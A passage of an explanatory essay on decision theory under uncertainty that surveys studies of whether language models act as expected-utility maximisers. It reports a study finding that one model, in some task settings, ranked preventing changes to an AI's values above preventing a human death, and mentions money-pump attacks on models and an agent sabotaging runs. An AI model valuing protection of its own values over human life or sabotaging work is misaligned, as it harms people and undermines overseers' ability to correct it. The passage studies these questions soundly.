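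In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 models, Markowitz's method and refinements of it, with dividing the money equally among the available assets. They used seven datasets of monthly returns and tested each model on months not used for its estimates. None of the models was consistently better than equal division on return relative to risk, the sure return an investor would accept instead of the portfolio's uncertain one, or the amount of trading.

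The study's 2006 draft, *1/N*, calculates how much data the basic method would need to beat equal division, using figures typical of the US stock market. It would need more than 3,000 months of returns (250 years) with 25 assets and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50, whereas investors typically use five or ten years of data.

An example in the draft shows how optimisation magnifies errors. Two assets return 8% a year on average, with the same risk, and their returns move almost exactly together. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of the investor's money into it, funded by short-selling the second asset to the value of 535%.

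More sophisticated treatments of uncertainty didn't solve the problem. DeMiguel and colleagues report that several Bayesian models failed to outperform equal division, as did a "robust" model designed to guard against estimation errors. The model with the best ratio of return to risk left out average returns, because they are the hardest quantity to estimate, and excluded bets against assets. Its advantage over equal division was not statistically significant on any dataset.

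Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. Again no strategy beat equal division on all of them, but more strategies beat it on some. The basic method's ratio of return to risk was more than twice that of equal division on one dataset and less than a third of it on another. An investor who knew the kind of market in advance would sometimes do better to optimise, but equal division is hard to beat without that knowledge.

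Brighton and Gigerenzer explain such results in terms of *bias* and *variance*. A prediction rule has high bias if it is wrong on average, perhaps because it is too simple to fit the facts. It has high variance if its predictions change a lot with the particular data it receives. The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance.

Suppose the chance of a flood is 0.1 on three days of the week, 0.3 on three others and 0.2 on Sundays. After four weeks, a robot that estimates each weekday separately has only four mornings of data for each, and its average squared error is about 0.038. A robot that ignores the weekday and makes one estimate from all 28 mornings has an error of about 0.014. Its model is false because the chance does vary by weekday, but its estimate is much steadier because it uses more data. The detailed model becomes more accurate after about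 15 weeks of data.

This is a good argument for simple rules when data are scarce, but it isn't an argument against priors. A Bayesian robot whose prior treats weekdays as probably similar would start close to the single figure and move towards separate ones as data came in. Equal division makes a similar assumption, that no asset is known to be better than another. Its result also depends on how the investor lists the assets. If a fund manager splits one fund into two identical ones, the two together receive nearly double the original fund's share of the money.

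### Plans that the agent later abandons

Rules that use a set of priors have a drawback that appears only when the agent chooses more than once. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept later choices that most economists would find absurd.

Suppose someone who follows maxmin must choose between betting on "green or blue" and betting on "red or blue", but will first learn whether the ball is blue. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, she is choosing between green and red. Her best plan beforehand is to choose green if the ball isn't blue, because she then wins with probability two thirds, compared with a worst case of one third if she plans on red. Once she learns that the ball isn't blue, the chance of red is between one third and one, and the chance of green between zero and two thirds.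 Under maxmin she now prefers red, so she abandons her plan.

If she doesn't foresee this, a trader can exploit her. She starts with "red or blue", pays $1 to swap it for "green or blue", and, if the ball isn't blue, pays another $1 to swap back. Whatever the ball's colour, she ends up worse off than if she had refused to trade. If she does foresee it, she would rather not be told whether the ball is blue. Her bet is worth $6.67 without the news, but if she hears it she will end up holding "red or blue", which she values beforehand at $3.33. She would therefore pay up to $3.33 not to be told. By Good's theorem, an expected-utility maximiser that updates by Bayes' rule never has a reason to pay to avoid information.

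The same thing can happen to the robot. Suppose it knows that the river floods on exactly 20% of mornings, and that its sensor is either always right or always wrong, depending on wiring it knows nothing about. Without the sensor, the robot takes the river road, which averages 20 minutes. With the sensor, the probability of a flood could be anything from zero to one whether the alarm sounds or stays silent, so the maxmin robot goes over the hill, which takes 25 minutes. In the evening, the robot still judges the river road to be faster on average, so by its own standards it should unplug the sensor before morning.

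Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such an agent faces a trade-off and is not being irrational. Expected-utility maximisers satisfy both *consequentialism*, which means that their choices depend only on what can still happen, and *dynamic consistency*, which means that they carry out the plans they made. An agent that is free to have any attitude to unknown odds can't fully satisfy both. If it gives up dynamic consistency, it can still foresee its later choices and plan around them. On this view, listening to the sensor would do no harm if the robot could commit to taking the river road and ignoring the alarm, but it can't, so it unplugs the sensor.

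Giving up consequentialism has its own drawback, because sunk costs can then affect a person's choices. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's article, gives an example that we can adapt to our urn. A person may first pay a fee to receive $10 if the ball is blue. She then learns whether it is blue and, if it isn't, bets on red or green. If she doesn't pay the fee, her best plan is to bet on red. If she pays, her best plan is to bet on green, because she then wins if the ball is blue or green, which has a known chance of two thirds. Once she learns that the ball isn't blue, the fee is gone and she can no longer win the extra prize, but if she sticks to her plan, her bet still depends on whether she paid.

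Siniscalchi shares some of their misgivings about this. He notes that the most popular approach in applied work instead restricts the sets of priors an agent may have, which preserves consequentialism and a limited form of dynamic consistency.

An engineer can choose a whole policy by maxmin and build a robot that follows it, an option that a person may lack. The robot then won't unplug its sensor or let the trader exploit it. But like an updateless agent, it will keep acting on possibilities that its observations have ruled out. The designer can choose which of these drawbacks to accept but can't avoid all of them while allowing every set of priors.

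Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make Ellsberg's choices because they apply a good habit in the wrong place. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet on unknown odds may have rigged them, so suspicion is wise, but nobody rigs the urn in a psychologist's laboratory. This suggests using maxmin where an opponent can influence the odds. It suits a robot better when a rival controls the sluice than when the robot merely hasn't seen the flood records.

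### Where does the range come from?

We assumed that p lay between 0.1 and 0.45. The maxmin robot would have taken the river road if the top of the range had been 0.29, but gone over the hill if it had been 0.31. The robot may have no more reason to choose one limit than the other.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that without information any choice of prior is arbitrary, so it is more rational to admit that one has no basis for a prior than to pretend to have one. This is a persuasive criticism of false precision. But a range of probabilities with exact endpoints is also precise, and a designer who can't defend a single probability of 0.275 will find it just as hard to defend an endpoint of 0.45.

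Data can narrow the range of estimates from a set of priors if the priors' strength is limited. Take every Beta prior that counts for ten mornings of experience, including the optimist's and the pessimist's from earlier. Before any data, their estimates of the flood rate cover everything between 0 and 1. After n mornings with k floods, they run from k/(n + 10) to (k + 10)/(n + 10). If the river floods on a fifth of mornings, the top of the range falls below 0.3 after 70 mornings, and a maxmin robot that can see the river from home then takes the river road. Enough data can therefore outweigh a set of priors, as it can a single prior, but someone has to choose the figure of ten. If the set includes Beta priors of every strength, the range stays at 0 to 1 however much data arrives, because some prior in the set is always strong enough to outweigh the data.

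A robot with such a wide range will go over the hill every day. If there is also a small chance that a bridge on each road is about to collapse, its safest option may be to stay in the depot. DiGiovanni proposes that an agent count one act as better than another only if it is better under *every* prior in the set. By that rule, neither road is better even when the range is only 0.1 to 0.45. The economist Truman Bewley suggested that such an agent stay with what it is already doing unless something else is better under every prior. The robot would then deliver the parcels, but by whichever road it took first.

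Expected-utility theory offers no better account of where beliefs come from. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that the Bayesian method doesn't answer basic questions such as what makes beliefs reasonable. An advantage of using a set of priors is that it shows how much the decision depends on which prior is reasonable. If each road is best for some values of p in the robot's range, the robot can tell that a better estimate of p would be worth having. A robot that starts with the single value 0.275 may not notice this.

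### Which rules still need a list of states?

Maxmin, minimax regret and Choquet expected utility all start from Savage's table. They don't require one probability per column, but someone still has to list the columns. A robot that considers every value of p from 0 to 1 is no better prepared for a by-law than one that uses 0.275, since neither has a column for it. Caution about the listed states may even make matters worse. The maxmin robot takes the hill road every morning to avoid floods, which exposes it daily to any unlisted hazard there. Binmore's rule also needs the events to be describable in advance.

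Appel and Kosoy's agent needs a list of possible observations and a list of models, but the models don't have to include causes. The model "The river road's expected time is never above 22 minutes" holds despite a by-law, a landslide or any other event that doesn't push the expected time above that limit. If a landslide does make the model false, the agent loses that guarantee but keeps any weaker one that is still true, such as a limit of 60 minutes.

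Simple heuristics need no states, and neither does the case-based rule, which relies on remembered trips. "Take the hill road unless it is blocked" works the same way whether a by-law, a flood or a fallen tree closes the river road. The designer needs only a list of roads and a way to recognise a blocked one. But the robot can't work out when the rule has stopped being a good one, so somebody has to check the results from time to time, including those of roads the robot doesn't normally take.

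## Do current AI systems behave like expected-utility maximisers?

Developers train a language model to predict text, and then to give answers and take actions that score well. They don't write a utility function into it, but the model may still behave as if it had one, just as a delivery robot with one hard-wired rule can maximise expected utility without calculating anything.

If a model maximises expected utility, its preferences should stay the same however someone asks about them. Its choices between gambles should fit the same utilities as its choices between certain outcomes. It should also pursue the same goal competently in different settings. Any behaviour fits some utility function over histories, so a function that fits a model's choices must also predict choices that weren't used to construct it.

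### Forcing a model to choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They showed each model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and calculated how often the model chose each outcome as a percentage.

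They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two outcomes each have a variance of 0.5 and their means differ by 1, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. If the means differ by 2, it should do so 98% of the time.

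Fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately for more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. Newer models give similar results. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices between investment portfolios and found transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1. It also found that a model's choice between two options can depend on which other options are available, as the minimax-regret robot's did when the ferry appeared.

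An expected-utility maximiser needs more than a ranking, so Mazeika and colleagues also had the models compare lotteries with ordinary outcomes. The gap between the utility fitted to a lottery and the lottery's expected utility shrank as models became more capable. This was also true when the models had to supply the odds themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be an average over the possible candidates, weighted by how likely the model thinks each is to win. These results are stronger evidence than a good ranking, because the utility scale came from how consistently a model chose between outcomes, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derive theirs from lotteries. The theory doesn't guarantee that the two scales agree.

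Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models they checked, hardly changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors, renamed the options or put long software logs before the questions. The order of the options sometimes mattered, however. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always answered "A", whichever option was listed as A. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. The researchers take the fixed letter as a sign of indifference and count such cases as 50:50, which makes their fitted utilities predict better.

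But always answering "A" could also indicate a preferential gap, as between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Thornley's test would be to raise the $3,000 slightly and see whether the model still answered "A". A jump to $10,000 is too large to settle whether there is a gap. Counting these answers as 50:50 therefore assumes that the model's preferences are complete, which the experiment was meant to test.

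### Gambles with stated odds

Recent models do well on simple gambles. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) records how often models chose a gamble over a sure sum when the gamble had the higher expected value, and how often they did so when the sure sum was worth more.

| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14% |
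| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 57% |

All but the oldest of these models usually declined a gamble worth the same as the sure sum. A utility function can represent this as risk aversion. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that were worth less than the sure sum. Some models' choices also depended on the version of the experiment. Kimi K2.5 took the worse gamble on 10% of trials in one version and on 26% in another.

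In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and found that models that reasoned before answering violated them less often. One small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, switched from a guaranteed sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. But when the prompt told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. A separate utility function could describe its choices under the fear prompt, but an observer would then need to know which prompts change the function and how.

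These gambles are small worlds, in which every prize and probability is listed. When Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a choice between a known 50% chance of winning and a bet on an unknown mixture, it strongly preferred the known chance. This preference fits a single set of probabilities, unlike the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn, because the model may have assigned the bet on the mixture a less than 50% chance of winning.

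A model may also have to estimate its own chance of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models decide whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail, and inferred each model's utility function from its decisions and its own estimates of success. All the functions rose with profit. However, a model that overestimates its abilities can maximise expected utility by its own estimates and still lose money.

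Models can also lose money because their choices are inconsistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers successfully used Dutch books and money pumps against language models. According to the coherence argument, advanced AI systems won't be vulnerable to such losses, so these results count against the argument only if they persist as models improve.

### Better outcomes and different tasks

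A fitted ranking covers only the outcomes on its list. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model's preferences extend to slightly different outcomes. For example, a model that prefers partial relief from a disease to some other outcome should also prefer a complete cure to that outcome. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each.

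For each pairing of an outcome with an alternative, a model passed if it never chose a better version of the outcome less often than a worse one. Models passed in 59.5% of cases on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, passed in 80.1%. When models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so the failures didn't come from misunderstanding the versions.

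This is a strict test, since losing one more trial out of 20 at a single step is enough to fail. A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through its initial training had the lowest pass rate, 10.1%. Yet a curve that only rose or only fell fitted its answers almost perfectly, which suggests most of the reversals were small. The models therefore have rough preferences, but not the exact ranking that a single utility function requires.

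Ajayi and colleagues also found no steady improvement with size. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 passed in 58.6% of cases, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in 74.3% and the smallest, nano, in 58.2%. Reasoning raised the pass rate by 17 to 33 percentage points for these three models but lowered it for another. These results undermine the claim that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, at least on this stricter test. But developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so size is an imperfect guide to capability.

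Changing the task has a larger effect than rewording the question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, 2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed (the average correlation between tasks was 0.96). For example, saving a life still tended to rank above receiving money. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

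The rates at which models traded one outcome for another also varied between settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and the typical difference between two settings was about 1.55 times. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

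A model writing a Reddit post may choose what such a post would say rather than what it would itself bring about. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes the model's own preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. Either way, an observer has to know the task to predict the model's choices. The observer could include the task in the description of every outcome, but then the utilities fitted for essays would not predict choices in video scripts.

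*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. This resembles Wentworth's committee of subagents. One might also expect it of a system trained on text written by people who disagree.

### Do models work for what they prefer?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences don't depend on answering "A" or "B", but the answers are still only statements about what a model would choose.

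Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the preferences also affect the quality of a model's work. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, which was one the model had ranked either high or low. Judges then compared a piece of work from each condition without knowing which outcome had been promised for which piece.

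The judges preferred the work done with the favoured outcome as the prize 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because when the prompt urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The prize did affect their work when it was something harmful, as the judges then preferred that work in only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated prize.

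An expected-utility maximiser that could improve its work without giving up much would work harder for the outcome it preferred. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or may have preferred following the user's instructions to any prize, but in either case the ranking of outcomes leaves out what mattered most to their behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap. Models seemed to care more about others when answering questions than when playing games where they could cooperate or look after themselves.

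### Consistent errors and random errors

A model could also have a single goal but pursue it unreliably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same task and split the models' errors into a consistent part, the squared bias, and a random part, the variance. Brighton and Gigerenzer used the same split to compare prediction rules, but here it applies to repeated runs of one trained model. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of total error. Suppose a robot should deliver a parcel to house number 12. If it always goes to number 14, its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it goes to number 10 half the time and to number 14 the other half, its average is right, so its squared bias is 0, its variance is 4 and its error-incoherence is 1.

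Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about a model's attitudes to safety. Errors were more random on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among runs on the same question, errors were also more random in the longer runs, even though these were about as accurate as the shorter ones. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

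They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias and variance were both lower in larger networks, but bias fell faster with size. A model's errors can therefore become more random as it improves. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, the total error falls from 10 to 2, but error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

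Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, partly because very few of the possible systems of this kind act as optimisers. But training can produce systems with properties that are rare among the possible ones, such as the ability to add whole numbers correctly.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this technical sense of "incoherence" is not the ordinary one, and that the experiments couldn't support conclusions about future alignment whatever their results. The first objection has some force. A robot that takes a different road each morning but always delivers the parcel has no error on this measure, while another with the same goal may have high variance because it misreads house numbers. Random errors on a science question are also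 weak evidence about a model's goals.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) criticises the error-incoherence score for counting all error as variance when each run gives a single answer and the most common answer is correct. Suppose a model answers correctly on 90 runs out of 100 and gives the same wrong answer on the other ten. Its score is close to 1, so an agent that sabotaged one run in ten by giving the same wrong answer each time would count as entirely incoherent. If the model gave that wrong answer on 90 runs, its score would be about 0.11.

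The effect of longer reasoning is also hard to interpret. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested. A model may, for instance, reason for longer on a particular run because it is already unsure. Hägele and colleagues' results give this some support, since in most models, allowing longer reasoning slightly reduced the random share of errors. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the score combines failures with different causes and remedies.

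Hägele and colleagues think none of their tasks meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. When training does reward the wrong thing, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about capable systems that have learned the wrong goal.

### Measuring goal-directedness

One can instead ask how well a goal predicts what an agent does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start with a candidate utility function and use it to predict the agent's actions. For a single decision, the predicted probability of an action is proportional to

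exp(β × expected utility of the action),

where β represents how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it nearly always takes the best action. They choose the β that predicts the agent best. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the agent's actual choices, minus what random guessing would achieve.

In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its move has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. So does one that always runs away from it, because the measure also counts systematic avoidance as a goal.

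The emptiness objection applies again if the utility function can depend on the agent's own actions, because any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation then gets the top score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would be uninformative to score a language model on the text it produces. Researchers have to measure results outside the agent, such as where the cheese ends up, and the score can be misleadingly low if the agent is pursuing a result that nobody thought to measure.

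A high score is evidence that an agent pursues a goal, and the evidence is stronger when the goal is harder to achieve by accident. In a small simulated world, the best policy's score fell as the target area grew, because more policies would have reached the area anyway. The score applies only to the situations tested. For example, a goal may predict a robot's behaviour perfectly on familiar roads because it happens to coincide with the robot's real goal there.

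*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) responds to the emptiness objection by using the fact that some policies are best for many more reward functions than others. It scores a policy by taking the chance of getting it when one draws a reward function at random and finds a good policy for it, and dividing that by the chance of getting it when one draws a policy at random. If the chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the policy scores 10. In worlds with ten states, policies that kept many states within reach tended to score higher than those that stayed where they were. Xu and Rivera also trained some versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on every word of a text and others on only a few words. A program could usually distinguish the two kinds by their internal activity, but that difference in training is a very distant proxy for having a goal.

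It is easier to give a language model a goal and see how well it pursues it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a given goal, so that a model doesn't score badly just for lacking an ability. Most models did not use their abilities fully. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's actions with the best possible ones and looks for information about the goal in its internal activity. The agent coped with some changes of setting, but did worse on harder tasks and when something resembling the goal distracted it. Because both studies give the model its goal, they don't show that it has a goal of its own that it would keep in another conversation.

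### Describing a model and designing one

A single utility function gives a good description of models that reason about gambles with stated odds, and a fairly good one of rankings within one kind of task. The 2026 studies don't overturn those results from *Utility Engineering*, but they do overturn the broader reading that a model keeps one set of exchange rates across tasks and acts on it. The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, already have stronger successors. The gains from reasoning suggest that later models may be more consistent, but the results for different sizes of GPT-5.4 give no reason to expect this from scale alone.

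These results don't settle whether engineers should make models more consistent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their test as a training signal, since it is hard to trust an agent when its choice in one case is little help in predicting its choice in the next. *Revealed Rationality* proposes something similar for the axioms of choice, but warns that a model could satisfy them all and still have a terrible prior and a terrible utility function. Mazeika and colleagues tried to change the preferences themselves by training a small model to match the votes of simulated citizens. They report that this reduced its political bias, including in situations it hadn't trained on. But Zhou and Ackerman's findings suggest that changing a model's answers to questions about outcomes may not change how it works.

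Engineers also use language models to estimate other people's utilities. A shopping agent might use a model to estimate how much a customer would pay for various items, fit a utility function to the estimates and buy whatever scores highest. If the model estimates that she would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested such estimates and found that no single utility function could reproduce them faithfully. The agent may therefore maximise its fitted function perfectly and still buy the clock when the model's direct comparison favoured the lamp. Getting both separate prices and a direct comparison from the model before buying would at least reveal the conflict, and the agent could then ask the customer.
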